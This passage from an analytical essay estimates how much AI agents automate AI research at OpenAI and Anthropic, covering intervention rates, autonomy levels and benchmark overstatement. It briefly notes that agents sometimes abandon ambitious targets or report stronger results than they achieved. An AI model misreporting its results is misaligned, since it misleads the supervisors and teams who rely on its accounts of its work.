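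OpenAI used an AI classifier to examine researchers' requests to coding agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person and judge whether the agent succeeded. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours. This figure leaves out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Longer tasks generally needed more help than shorter ones.

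OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of AI R&D tasks. Output grew in every category between January and August, notably in technical help and monitoring runs. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for helping researchers troubleshoot experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output. That share probably understates the agents' influence, since a decision about what to try next may fit in a paragraph, while the code to try it runs to thousands of lines.

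Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that by November agents could finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam calculates that extending METR's trend to 1 September gives a task length of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. This is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which would therefore be about 12 minutes.

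Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation, which isn't a METR measurement. Real requests can also be vague or impossible, and researchers may make harder requests as the models improve, which would keep the success rate down. Even so, Naam's main point seems right. Benchmarks favour tasks a program can grade, and agents are less reliable on the work researchers actually give them. Naam made little use of data from Anthropic because the company had published less detail.

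OpenAI's intervention rate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 26%, because OpenAI counted interventions among tasks that researchers gave to agents and the agents completed successfully, while Anthropic's percentage covers all the work on its list, including work that nobody gave to Claude. An intervention also doesn't rule out AL4, because a supervisor can correct the course of the work at that level.

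Suppose a company has 100 equally weighted tasks. Researchers give 50 of them to agents, the agents succeed at 30, and people intervene in 16 of those 30, so the intervention rate is 53%. If each intervention was one brief correction, AI may have led all 30 tasks, or 30% of the total. If people directed every step of the 16, AI led only 14%. If researchers had instead given the agents all 100 tasks, and the agents had succeeded at 60 with interventions in 32, both shares would double but the intervention rate would still be 53%.

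### What keeps work below AL5

In these results, AI did well at some research and badly at some engineering. Opus 5.5 was more efficient than the experts at designing experiments, a research task, when it had a score to improve. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents failed at 75% of the engineering work of writing complex code for inference (running a trained model), although they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs. A clear and quick test of success helps a great deal in both research and engineering, but it doesn't make every task easy.

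Anthropic found no work at AL5, which is what one would expect for open-ended research given these tests. An agent that abandons its ambitious targets on the first day, or reports a stronger result than it has, needs someone to make it return to the work. People also have to choose the problem, and none of the tests shows a model doing that as well as an experienced researcher.

For well-specified work, the main obstacle may be reliability. If a project has ten steps and an agent completes each one 80% of the time, it completes all ten without a failure only 11% of the time. If a supervisor catches each failure and has the agent try again, the project can still get done with the agent doing most of the work, which is AL4. The supervisor can safely leave only when failures are rare, or when software detects them and they are easy to fix. A broken data pipeline meets the second condition much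 better than a false research result, which could mislead a team for weeks.

Despite these test results, Claude may sometimes have worked autonomously at Anthropic. OpenAI's experience with Luna suggests that models can already do some substantial tasks at or near AL5. Each node gets a single level, so one autonomous training run among forty supervised ones probably wouldn't affect the index.
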